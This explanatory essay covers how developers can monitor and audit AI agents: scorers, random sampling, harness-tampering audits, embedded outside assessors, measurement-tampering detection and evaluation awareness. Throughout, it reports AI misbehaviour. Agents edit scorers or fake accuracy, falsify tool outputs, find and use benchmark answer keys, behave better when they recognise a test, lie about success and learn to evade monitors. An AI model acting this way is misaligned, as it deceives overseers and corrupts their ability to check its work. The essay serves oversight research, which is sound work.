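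**Scoring what the agent did.** OpenAI is expanding its use of scorers that judge how an agent completed a task and reward it for reporting a broken task or stopping safely. These scorers are safest when they rely on evidence the agent can't easily avoid leaving. If a hash shows that someone changed the test script, the developer can withdraw the reward with little risk, because there is no less detectable way to make the same change, so $d$ in the formula above is close to 1. But Redwood Research warns that training on outputs can also change the agent's reasoning indirectly, so the developer still has to check whether the reasoning remains readable.

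A developer who finds misbehaviour might stop the run, or return to an earlier version of the model and retrain it on repaired tasks. OpenAI is setting thresholds to decide whether misbehaviour calls for immediate containment, changes during training, or changes before the next run. Stopping or rewinding a run also selects for models that look good to the monitor, but much more weakly than penalising individual episodes does. Ten yes-or-no decisions about a run can convey at most 10 bits about what the monitor catches, whereas a penalty on each of ten million episodes can convey up to ten million bits.

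A developer could train only the style of a model's reasoning, penalising strange uses of words to keep the reasoning readable but never penalising the plans it describes. This is riskier than the other options because the scorer has to read the reasoning, so the content may affect the scores anyway.

The first three can be combined, and developers should try each of them before penalizing a model's reasoning. A developer that does train against a monitor should keep a second one, built with different methods and data, that never affects the reward. If the first monitor's alerts fall while the second's don't, the model has probably learned to evade the first.

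## Inspectors, random checks and independent measurements

A monitor that never affects the reward gives a developer a second measurement to compare with the first. Electricity companies make a similar comparison when they look for stolen power.

### The feeder meter

A *feeder meter* measures the electricity entering a cable that might supply 30 houses. The utility compares its reading with the prepayment tokens it has sold to those houses, as Anderson describes in *Monitoring and Metering*. The comparison relies on the conservation of energy. Whatever enters the cable must leave it somewhere:

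$$F = \sum_{i=1}^{30} E_i + L + T$$

$F$ is the energy that passes the feeder meter, $E_i$ is the energy recorded by house $i$'s meter, $L$ is the energy the cable loses as heat, and $T$ is the energy stolen, for example through a wire that bypasses a meter. If the utility knew the other terms exactly, it could find $T$ by subtraction.

The utility knows how many tokens each house bought, but not how much electricity it used. Customers hoard tokens, and meter readers lie about when they read the feeder meter. Suppose a feeder serves 30 houses that each use 10 kilowatt-hours a day. If the reader comes a day later than the records say, the feeder total is 300 kilowatt-hours too high, which is as much as one house uses in a month. If ten customers each buy 30 kilowatt-hours that they don't use yet, sales rise by 300 and hide a theft of that size. Even when there is a real theft, the difference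 between the feeder total and sales doesn't identify which house is responsible. Anderson therefore treats the difference as a source of leads for investigators and a rough check on the utility's accounts.

Comparing longer periods makes it easier to tell theft from hoarding and misdated readings. Hoarding and misdated readings matter only at the start and end of the period, so their effect doesn't keep growing, whereas a theft of 300 kilowatt-hours a month adds up to 3,600 in a year.

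AI developers can make several comparisons of this kind:

| Second measurement | What the developer compares | Innocent reason for a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | Pass rates on visible and hidden tests | An honest solution is too slow or misses an unusual case |
| Rescoring by another team | The original scores and those from a separately written scorer | The teams interpreted an ambiguous task differently |
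| Computing records | The work an agent reports and the processor time it used | The agent found a faster method |
| Network records | The agent's transcript and the gateway's log | A program downloaded an update in the background |

None of these is backed by a conservation law. Energy that leaves a cable must have entered it, even if someone tampered with the meters, but a correct program can fail either set of tests and an incorrect one can pass both. Agreement between measurements also proves little. Three of the partial methods in *EvilGenie* passed the hidden tests, and two teams can make the same mistake about what a task requires. The closest equivalent to an energy balance is a count of rewards, because the trainer should receive exactly one for each episode it uses. A count can reveal a missing or repeated reward, but it can't show whether a reward has the wrong value.

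The gap between visible and hidden test results is more informative when averaged over many episodes than in any single episode. If the pass rate on visible tests rises from 60% to 80% during training while the rate on hidden tests stays at 58%, the model has probably learned to exploit the visible tests. This comparison works only while the hidden results stay out of the reward. A developer who repeatedly picks the version of a model with the best hidden score will also gradually make the hidden tests less reliable.

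### How many episodes to check

A second measurement can be too expensive to make every time. To enforce limits on truck drivers' hours, Britain checks a sample of recorded journeys against its network of number-plate cameras, and examines a company more closely when the two don't match.

The formula for finding exposed reasoning in a random sample also works for tampering. If a fraction $f$ of episodes were tampered with, $n$ random checks find at least one case with probability $1-(1-f)^n$. With 1% of episodes tampered with, 300 checks find at least one case 95% of the time. With 0.1%, they find one only 26% of the time, and the inspector would need about 3,000 checks to get back to 95%. The total number of episodes hardly matters, so 300 checks work about as well for a run of 50 million episodes as for one of 50,000.

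The formula assumes that the inspector recognises tampering on sight. If the inspector recognises only a fraction $r$ of the cases, $f$ becomes $rf$:

| Episodes with tampering | Cases the inspector recognises | Checks | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | All | 300 | 95% |
| 1% | Half | 300 | 78% |
| 1% | One in ten | 300 | 26% |
| 0.1% | All | 300 | 26% |
| 0.1% | All | 3,000 | 95% |

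An inspector who misses nine cases in ten will find about as many as an inspector who misses none would find if the cases were ten times as rare. The developer can estimate $r$ from how often reviewers catch planted violations.

Small samples are enough to catch obvious tampering. About 7% of the transcripts from the July 2026 incident contained falsified tool outputs, so someone who had read 40 at random would have had a 95% chance of seeing at least one that did.

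The sample also has to be unpredictable, and nobody should be able to tidy up an episode after learning that the inspector has chosen it. With the logs described earlier, the developer and an outside inspector could work in this order:

1. The developer closes a batch of episodes and sends the inspector its Merkle root.
2. The inspector draws episode numbers at random.
3. The developer hands over the full records, and the inspector checks them against the root.
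4. The inspector scores the submissions again on a clean machine and compares the transcripts with the gateway's log.

If the developer can't produce a record, the inspector should count that as a failure. Otherwise the developer could lose the inconvenient ones.

Following leads finds tampering efficiently but, as in Cyprus, overstates how common it is. A random sample gives an unbiased estimate. If $n$ random checks find nothing, the inspector can still say with 95% confidence that the share of items with recognisable tampering is below about $3/n$, or 1% for 300 checks.

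Sampling is weakest against a single important act. If a run has 100,000 episodes and the inspector checks 300 at random, an engineer who falsifies one episode has a 99.7% chance of escaping. A single edit to the scorer can corrupt every later reward, so developers should review every change to it.

### Auditing changes to the harness

Some AI systems change their own harness. A *self-improving agent* of this kind proposes edits to its code, runs the new version on some tasks, and keeps it if it scores well. If the agent can also edit the scoring code, a new version can get a high score by changing that code instead of doing the tasks well.

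*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) tested whether language models can find such edits. In one example, two lines in a large, mostly harmless change replace the measured accuracy with 1.0 just before the program saves it.

They classify each case in two ways. One label gives the part of the loop where the failure occurs:

- *execution*, which runs a version of the agent
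- *evaluation*, which turns its output into a score
- *selection*, which decides which versions to keep
- *recording*, which stores results and decisions
- *propagation*, which passes code or memory on to later versions

The other label gives the obligation that the edit violates. There are seven, shown here with an invented example of each:

| Obligation | What must be true | Example of a violation |
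|---|---|---|
| Measurement validity | The measurement supports the conclusion that people draw from it | A program counts as correct if it finishes without crashing |
| Representational fidelity | The record matches what happened | The stored accuracy is always 1.0 |
| Procedural integrity | The calculation or decision follows its rules | The score averages the best three runs instead of all five |
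| Access boundaries | The agent uses only what it may use | The training code reads the held-out answers |
| Protected artifacts | Protected files keep their contents | An edit weakens a protected test |
| Provenance | Each result belongs to the right version and run | A new version gets an older version's score |
| Completeness | Nothing required is missing | Failed tasks drop out of the average |

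The saved accuracy of 1.0 is a failure of representational fidelity in recording. Neither label depends on the agent's intention, so an auditor can assign both by comparing the code before and after the change. CAISI's definition of cheating also doesn't depend on what the model intended.

Real changes don't come with reliable labels, so Wang and colleagues took recorded changes from three self-improving systems and had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol insert one to five pairs of edits into each change. One edit in each pair violates an obligation. The other is in the same place and seems to serve the same purpose, but violates nothing. Because GPT-5.6 Sol wrote both, an auditor can't succeed just by recognising its style.

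Auditors then had two tasks. In *classification*, with 1,765 samples, they judged an edit that the researchers pointed out. In *localisation*, with 1,801 samples, they had to find the tampering in the whole change themselves. These are the results for some of the auditors:

| Auditor | Classification accuracy | Tampered edits found | Harmless edits flagged | Cost of the localisation test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
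| Random guessing | 49.6% | 7.6% | 8.5% | – |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 56.0% | 24.8% | 0.2% | $15 |
| Grok 4.6 | 83.6% | 59.8% | 3.2% | $120 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 84.2% | 9.4% | $169 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.6% | 74.9% | 6.3% | $8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.6% | 86.7% | 9.3% | $244 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, after training for the task | 53.5% | 83.4% | 81.2% | $4 |

The small Qwen model in the last row found nearly as many tampered edits as the best auditors, but it also flagged four out of five harmless ones, so both error rates matter. Even the good auditors often couldn't explain what was wrong, and none identified the right obligation for more than about 61% of the tampered edits.

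The test may be easier than real auditing in one respect, because GPT-5.6 Sol wrote all the tampering, guided by real examples that the researchers picked by hand. The test therefore leaves out tampering that GPT-5.6 Sol wouldn't generate, which other models in its family might also miss.

### How many of the flags are right

Wang and colleagues next used GPT-5.6 Luna, which was cheap and fairly accurate, to audit published runs from five systems. Four of these improve themselves by rewriting agents or their workflows. The fifth, ScientistOne, does automated research. It doesn't rewrite its harness, but its agents edit the workspaces where they do their tasks.

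| System | Iterations with at least one finding | Findings per iteration |
|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 |
| DGM | 63.1% | 1.18 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 |

These rates are alarming, but they count what Luna flagged, and nobody has verified labels for these runs. How many flags are right depends on how common tampering is. Suppose 5% of edits are tampered with, and Luna makes errors at the same rates as in the test. Out of 1,000 edits:

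| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered | 37 | 13 | 50 |
| Harmless | 60 | 890 | 950 |
| Total | 97 | 903 | 1,000 |

Only 37 of the 97 flags, about 38%, are right, because harmless edits are so much more common.

The problem is worse for whole iterations, because each one can contain many edits. If an iteration has $m$ harmless edits and no tampering, and Luna's mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false finding is

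$$1-(1-0.063)^m$$

This is 18% for 3 edits, 48% for 10 and 85% for 29. False alarms alone could therefore produce rates as low as AFlow's or as high as ADAS's, depending on how much code each system changes at a time. This also makes differences between the systems hard to interpret.

The true rates could still be high. The harmless edits in the test were designed to look like tampering, so ordinary edits probably cause fewer false alarms. Luna also missed a quarter of the planted cases. Some of the tampering in these systems was certainly real, since the researchers had found their guiding examples by hand. Wang and colleagues manually inspected a sample of Luna's findings, but the main paper doesn't report what share they confirmed, which would be the most useful number for judging how common harness tampering is.

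Wang and colleagues report that many findings persisted. The final best agents had inherited an average of 5.2 findings in HyperAgents and 3.5 in DGM, and some of these dated from the first ten iterations of runs that lasted 80 to 100. False alarms also persist, because if Luna wrongly flags a piece of code, the finding is counted for as long as the code survives. But if even some of the early findings are real, it makes sense to review the first changes most carefully, since every later version may inherit them.

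An auditor of this quality is useful as a filter. In the example with 1,000 edits, a person would read 97 instead of all of them. A second auditor could shorten the list. If Claude Opus 5 checked Luna's flags and its mistakes were independent of Luna's, about 31 tampered and 6 harmless edits would stay flagged, so roughly 85% of the remaining flags would be right. The two auditors' mistakes probably overlap, so the improvement would be smaller. Someone should also read a random sample of the unflagged edits, because 13 of them are tampered.

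A developer can avoid much of this work by putting the scorer where the self-improving agent can't edit it. Reviewers then have far fewer changes to examine, and people will have written or requested most of them.

### Two people for every change

*Separation of duties* means dividing a sensitive job so that nobody can both do something wrong and conceal it. Clark and Wilson's 1987 paper *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* gives the example of buying supplies. If different people order the goods, record their arrival and approve the payment, an employee can't easily pay for goods that never came. Tachograph workshops lacked this protection, because a mechanic could destroy evidence with the same card used to recalibrate the instrument.

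For a scorer, a developer could divide the work like this:

| Duty | Who does it | What they can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Write the change | An engineer | Approve it |
| Approve the change | Someone whose own results don't depend on the scores | Edit the code after approving it |
| Install the change | An automatic program that checks for both signatures | Accept a version that lacks one |
| Keep the record of changes | Staff outside the training team | Change the scorer |

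The approval should cover the exact hash of the new version, so that nobody can add another line afterwards. The same rule should apply to time limits, lists of required tests and the list of approved versions, since changing any of them can alter a score without changing the scorer's code.

When a scorer breaks at night and only one engineer is available, the developer could let that engineer install a repair alone but hold back the affected rewards until a second person approves it. This causes some delay, but it removes the temptation to create a permanent exception for emergencies.

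If one copy of a model approves a change that another copy wrote, the approval may not be an independent check, because both copies may have the same blind spot or the same reason to prefer a lenient scorer. At least one signature should come from a human, using a key that no AI agent can access. A model can still audit the change before the human signs.

Two-person approval also fails if both people want the same false result. Two engineers who need a high score before a product launch may both approve a generous scorer without discussing it. The inspector then has to come from outside the team, and perhaps from outside the company.

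### When the developer is the interested party

James Watt licensed his steam-engine patents for royalties based on each engine's revolutions, which a sealed counter recorded. His own inspectors read the counters, and they had good reason to look carefully because Watt would lose money if a reading was too low.

Britain arranged its electronic curfew tags very differently. The tags, worn on the ankle, report whether offenders are at home during their curfew. The contractor Serco supplied the tags, ran the computer systems and the call centre, and dealt with the courts. It also prosecuted people for breaking their curfews, using expert evidence from a subcontractor that had helped design the system. In 2013, Anderson was an expert witness for a woman whom Serco accused of tampering with her tag. The logs contained many false alarms, some unexplained. When the defence asked for the false-alarm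 statistics, the audit reports and a tag to test, Serco dropped the case.

Later that year it emerged that Serco and another contractor, G4S, had been overbilling the government since their contracts began in 2005. They had charged for tagging people who had been acquitted or were in prison, abroad or dead. Serco was fined £19.2 million in 2019, and G4S was fined £44.4 million in 2020. Deloitte also had to pay £4.2 million over its audits of Serco's tagging business, so having an outside auditor hadn't been enough to stop the overbilling.

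No seal on a tag could have prevented this fraud, because the false entries were in the bills. The government could probably have found it by checking a random sample of the people on a bill against prison and death records, which the contractors didn't control.

A later case depended on physical evidence. The company operating the tags said their material wasn't prone to fatigue fractures, and the government refused to reveal what the material was. Neither wanted to supply tags to the defence, so the defence obtained a court order for the company's tags to be fitted to Anderson and two colleagues. Two of the tags broke, and a test of a fragment showed that the plastic does suffer fatigue fractures.

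AI developers have a stake in the results they publish about their own models. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, examines Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Some developers could test several private versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

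The best of many scores tends to be too high, even if every vote is honest. Suppose 27 versions are equally good, and chance moves each score up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. Rechecking the votes behind that score would reveal nothing wrong. An inspector would need a list of all 27 tests, so the developer should have to register them before seeing any results.

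### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside evaluators used to test mainly finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the July incident, which arose much earlier in development. Since the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let outside assessors work inside their companies.

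Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun receiving "employee-like access". The team has six members. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, by the Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026), reports that they have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk evaluators. Anthropic can't veto the team's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories that it set in advance.

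OpenAI followed in November with four assessors, which OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one of these projects, which examines whether models try to subvert their developers' control and whether anyone would notice. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* covers another, a review of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking. The terms differ considerably:

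| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk evaluators | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected evaluations, many transcripts |
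| Redactions | Narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Further limits on publication | No veto | Nothing based on talks with staff unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently | No results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

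Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's programme but says it falls short of the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman promised in September. Transluce says its own access falls short too. One of the main gaps is access to staff conversations. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

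The ban on publishing results about internal models could matter more. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that the July incident involved an unreleased research prototype as well as GPT-5.6 Sol. If Transluce found a similar problem in such a prototype, it could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives an unredacted report, but not the public.

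METR's work at Anthropic shows how redactions can affect a finished report. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks there and held about fifteen interviews. They took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers.

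Anthropic could redact any non-public information from that report, not just the narrow categories it announced in October. METR began the work in August, so the report may have come under older terms. METR could at least publish its main conclusions and a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

METR also disagreed with its host, Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

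AI assessment depends heavily on judgement, unlike the inspection of shop scales, where the inspector has calibrated weights and a legal tolerance. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that AI companies don't make standard, verifiable claims about safety, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Two competent assessors could see the same evidence and disagree, so the public needs to know what the main evidence was to check either one's conclusion.

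An assessor also needs to choose what to examine. The arithmetic of random checks doesn't apply to a sample the developer selects, so 300 clean episodes picked by OpenAI would reveal little about the rest. METR's terms at OpenAI are promising. It will study the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, with access to episodes, saved versions of the model and monitoring records, and will set its own priorities within the agreed limits. It could therefore draw a random sample from that run, although OpenAI has excluded other runs from the first phase.

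Anthropic compares its arrangement to the resident examiners that regulators place in the largest banks. Those examiners work for the regulator and have a legal right to access whether or not the bank likes their findings. OpenAI, by contrast, approves each member of Transluce's team and decides whether to grant its requests for more access. Transluce plans to publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI declined.

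## False inputs and faulty judgement that no seal prevents

A reward can still be wrong even if a developer isolates the scorer, protects the log and uses attestation to confirm that the approved code ran. The scorer might have worked correctly on false information, just as tachographs correctly decrypted the pulses from a sensor in a fake gearbox. The AI system might have behaved differently because it recognised the test, or the scorer might have judged the work badly.

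### Detecting measurement tampering

*Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the AI alignment research group ARC, describes a thought experiment in which cameras film a diamond in a vault and an AI model predicts what they will show. The owner would see the same picture of the diamond whether it was still there or someone had tampered with the cameras, so the model may predict that picture for either reason.

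In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) define *measurement tampering* as an AI system manipulating several measurements to create the illusion of a good result without achieving it. They wanted to know whether a model that predicts measurements well also contains usable information about when those measurements are false.

They built four datasets, each with a *trusted* set of simple cases where people can be sure the measurements are right. Each dataset also has an *untrusted* set that includes *fake positives*, where every measurement indicates success but the real outcome was a failure. A detector has to find these without being told which untrusted cases are fake.

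| Dataset | What the measurements check | Example of a fake positive | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | The shine, hardness and printed contents of a vault in a short program | A robber swaps the diamond for an equally hard rock, and other code fakes the shine and the printout | Four methods beat simple baselines |
| Generated stories | What an auditor learns from a bank's website, a call to the bank and transaction records | The AI in the story forges the website and the records instead of making a profit | The best method was far from perfect |
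| Text properties | Three features that a certain rule would add to a text | Other rules add similar features | The best method beat the baselines but fell well short of the ceiling |
| Function correctness | Whether a program passes its tests | A function for adding two numbers doubles the first one, and the tests only add equal numbers | The baselines did better than the special methods |

The most successful method uses failed tampering to look for tampering that succeeded. Someone who fools two sensors but not the third leaves measurements that disagree, and a developer can see the disagreement without knowing the truth. Roger and colleagues trained a probe on a model's internal state to tell these inconsistent cases from trusted ones, then applied it to cases where all the measurements agreed. If the internal state in one of those cases resembles that of a failed attempt, tampering may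 have fooled every sensor.

They scored detectors by the chance that the detector rates a random real success as more genuine than a random fake. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The probe scored 0.95 on the diamonds and 0.86 on the stories. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) reran the same method in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* and got 0.985 and 0.961. They suspect the scores differ because of small differences in how the underlying models were initialised, and warn against comparing the two sets of results directly.

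If the scores for real and fake stories followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that caught 90% of the fakes would also flag about 40% of the real successes at 0.86, but only about 11% at 0.961.

Daniels and colleagues' own method came within 0.01 of the probe on the diamonds without using disagreements between measurements, so it might still work against a system that never leaves a failed attempt behind.

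These results are promising, but Roger and colleagues planted the tampering themselves, and the methods did worst on function correctness, the dataset closest to ordinary coding work. Johnston et al. (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried related detectors and found none that worked across all their models and tasks. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) reports that simple probes easily detect reward hacking by coding agents, but it did not test models trained to evade probes.

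A commenter on the announcement *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection* objected that nobody can build robust, redundant measurements for most important tasks. This is a serious problem for the probe because it needs measurements that can disagree. Ten tests that all run on a machine the agent controls may all be compromised at the same time.

### How Volkswagen's cars passed the test

A false reading can also come from a system that behaves well only while someone measures it. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them around California. A later presentation by CAFEE (2019), the West Virginia University emissions centre that did the study, identifies the models. A state laboratory also tested two of the cars on rollers, following the official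 driving cycle. The limit for nitrogen oxides was about 0.043 grams per kilometre.

| Car | In the laboratory | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 0.016 g/km, under 40% of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW X5 | Not tested | At or below the limit, except about 10 times the limit on hilly rural roads |

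The Jetta emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much on the road as in the laboratory. The researchers had warmed up the engines before the road tests, which should have lowered emissions.

In September 2015, Volkswagen admitted that software in its cars recognised the official emissions test and ran the emission controls fully only during it. The laboratory's instruments were accurate, so sealing them would not have prevented the cheating. US regulators' routine checks had missed it because they also used standard laboratory cycles. The West Virginia University project that found the excess emissions by testing cars on the road cost only about $69,000.

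In 2017, the EU began requiring new types of car to pass a road test with portable instruments as well as the laboratory test. It first allowed them to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, and lowered this to about 1.5 times from 2020. A manufacturer can still design for the conditions that count as a valid road test, but those are much broader than one fixed laboratory cycle.

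A gap between laboratory and road emissions doesn't prove cheating. In WVU Today's *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges* (2017), Carder says trip averages three to four times the laboratory figure would not be surprising. The Jetta's result was suspicious because its gap was much larger.

### Models that recognise evaluations

BrowseComp is a benchmark of over 1,200 questions that require difficult web research. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes what Anthropic found when it tested Claude Opus 4.6 on it. The model noticed that a question was oddly specific and combined many conditions, and guessed that it was taking a benchmark. It then identified the benchmark, found the answer key and used it. According to Rogero, Anthropic documented two successful and sixteen failed attempts to recover answer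 keys. These attempts involved a small share of the questions, but in the two successful cases the scorer measured the wrong skill even though it correctly matched the answer to the key.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models can recognise tests. They showed each model 746 records of conversations and agent tasks, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked which kind each record was. On the same scale from 0.5 to 1, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no ability to recognise tests to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

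A model that can tell when asked whether it is being tested may not consider the question while working. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite results from Anthropic's tools for reading a model's internal state, which found signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems from a coding benchmark and 16% of items in a test of destructive behaviour, but in under 1% of real conversations. In another evaluation, Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in about 9% of transcripts. Searching a model's written reasoning for such remarks will therefore probably miss many cases of test recognition.

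The evidence on whether recognition changes behaviour is mixed:

- *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did.
- OpenAI and Apollo Research got a different result when they intervened directly. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that suppressing a model's reasoning about being tested increased its covert misbehaviour, and adding such reasoning reduced it.
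- peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one sentence to a task, telling the model that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on a single task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

Anthropic reported that awareness of being tested seemed to shape a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

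Vishwarupe and colleagues define this missing figure as

$$\text{ED} = P_T - P_D$$

where $P_T$ is how often a model does something under test-like conditions and $P_D$ is how often it does so in ordinary use. In their example, a model schemes in 5% of tests and the developer wants a rate below 10% in use. If the model schemes 20 percentage points less often when tested, its rate in use is 25%, so it passes the test but fails the requirement.

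They also prove that an average score can't reveal the difference. Suppose one model always behaves well in tests and never in use, while another behaves well half the time everywhere. Both score 50% when the two settings are weighted equally. An evaluator has to measure the two settings separately, and running more tests of the same kind doesn't help. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

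### Testing AI in ordinary use

Examining what a model does for real users is like testing a car on the road. Rogero reports that Transluce searched real coding sessions for agents that lied about their success or weakened the checks on their work. It found high rates of both, and nearly 2% of the sessions contained severe cases. A developer can also slip a prepared task into ordinary traffic unannounced, which makes it harder for a model to recognize a test and behave well only then.

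These checks have limits that road tests don't. A request for help to sabotage a power station may never appear in a sample of ordinary traffic, and an evaluator can't test an agent on a real power station. Some tasks exist only as tests, so there is no ordinary version to compare them with. Users may not allow anyone to read their conversations. The developer also gets the results only after releasing the model, unless it can first try the model on its own staff's work.

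Developers can test an unreleased model by having it rewrite the last reply in a real conversation. Li and colleagues found that conversations written by Claude models looked more like real use to every model they tested, and this bias remained even after they regenerated the last nine messages. They recommend using conversations from the same family of models. Even then, differences between the requests in the two samples could produce a gap with an innocent explanation, so the developer should match the tasks as closely as possible.

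Carder's team could also fit the same kind of instrument to every exhaust pipe, but no instrument measures whether a real user got good advice, so a person or another model has to judge.

### Persuading the scorer

Human judges make mistakes even when nobody argues with them. Rogero recalls a simulated claw that was supposed to grab a ball but hovered in front of it instead, and the person watching thought it had succeeded.

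A language model can also persuade people through argument. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. Relative to the change after a neutral chat, elite competitive debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points and AI moved it by 12.9. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations.

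AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human message lengths and typing speeds, it made about 12 and only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a persuader had lied had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of its claims that were inaccurate.

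The effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, which would be too late to help a reviewer who has to approve an agent's work the same afternoon.

Hackenburg and colleagues mention the risk that an AI could persuade human auditors, but they didn't test it. Their participants discussed politics with an AI instructed to persuade them. The effect could be smaller on auditors, who can consult logs and have a professional reason to be sceptical. Still, it would be sensible for reviewers to examine the evidence before they read the agent's explanation, and for developers to limit the length of that explanation, since an agent doesn't need to converse with the person scoring it.

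Replacing a human judge with a model doesn't remove the problem. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, describes tests in which 12 model judges were broadly vulnerable to 15 kinds of attack. Changing only the template for a judge's instructions shifted its robustness by up to 40 percentage points. A commercial judging service with its own defences also gave much higher scores to manipulated answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) warns that model judges tend to be overconfident and that someone can exploit their random mistakes by generating many answers. If a judge has an independent 2% chance of wrongly passing each bad answer, it has an 87% chance of passing at least one of 100. Reinforcement learning also generates many attempts, so even a judge with a small error rate can pass some bad answers, and the model can learn from them.

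### No reference standard for a good answer

An inspector's test weights get their value from a chain of comparisons that ends at the kilogram. Until 2019, the kilogram was the mass of a metal cylinder kept near Paris. Scientists now define it by fixing the value of the Planck constant, a constant of nature, so any well-equipped laboratory can reproduce it.

A helpful or honest answer has no such standard. Developers usually check a scorer against another scorer, such as a panel of experts, and this can find only some of its errors. Suppose an answer's true quality is $v$, both scorers share a bias $b$, and each also makes its own random error, $e_1$ or $e_2$. The difference between their scores is

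$$s_1 - s_2 = (v + b + e_1) - (v + b + e_2) = e_1 - e_2$$

A bias that both scorers share cancels out when their scores are compared. If both overrate long, confident answers, they might give 8.0 and 7.9 to an answer that deserves 5, and their close agreement would make the scores look reliable. An inspector testing a scale, by contrast, knows the true value $v$ and can subtract it from the reading to reveal the bias.

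For helpfulness, $v$ may not be a single number, because two users can want different things from the same answer. Honesty is difficult because an honest answer matches what the speaker believes, and a model can give a correct answer that its own reasoning had rejected. Checking the facts therefore measures accuracy rather than honesty, and nobody has a standard for reading a model's beliefs.

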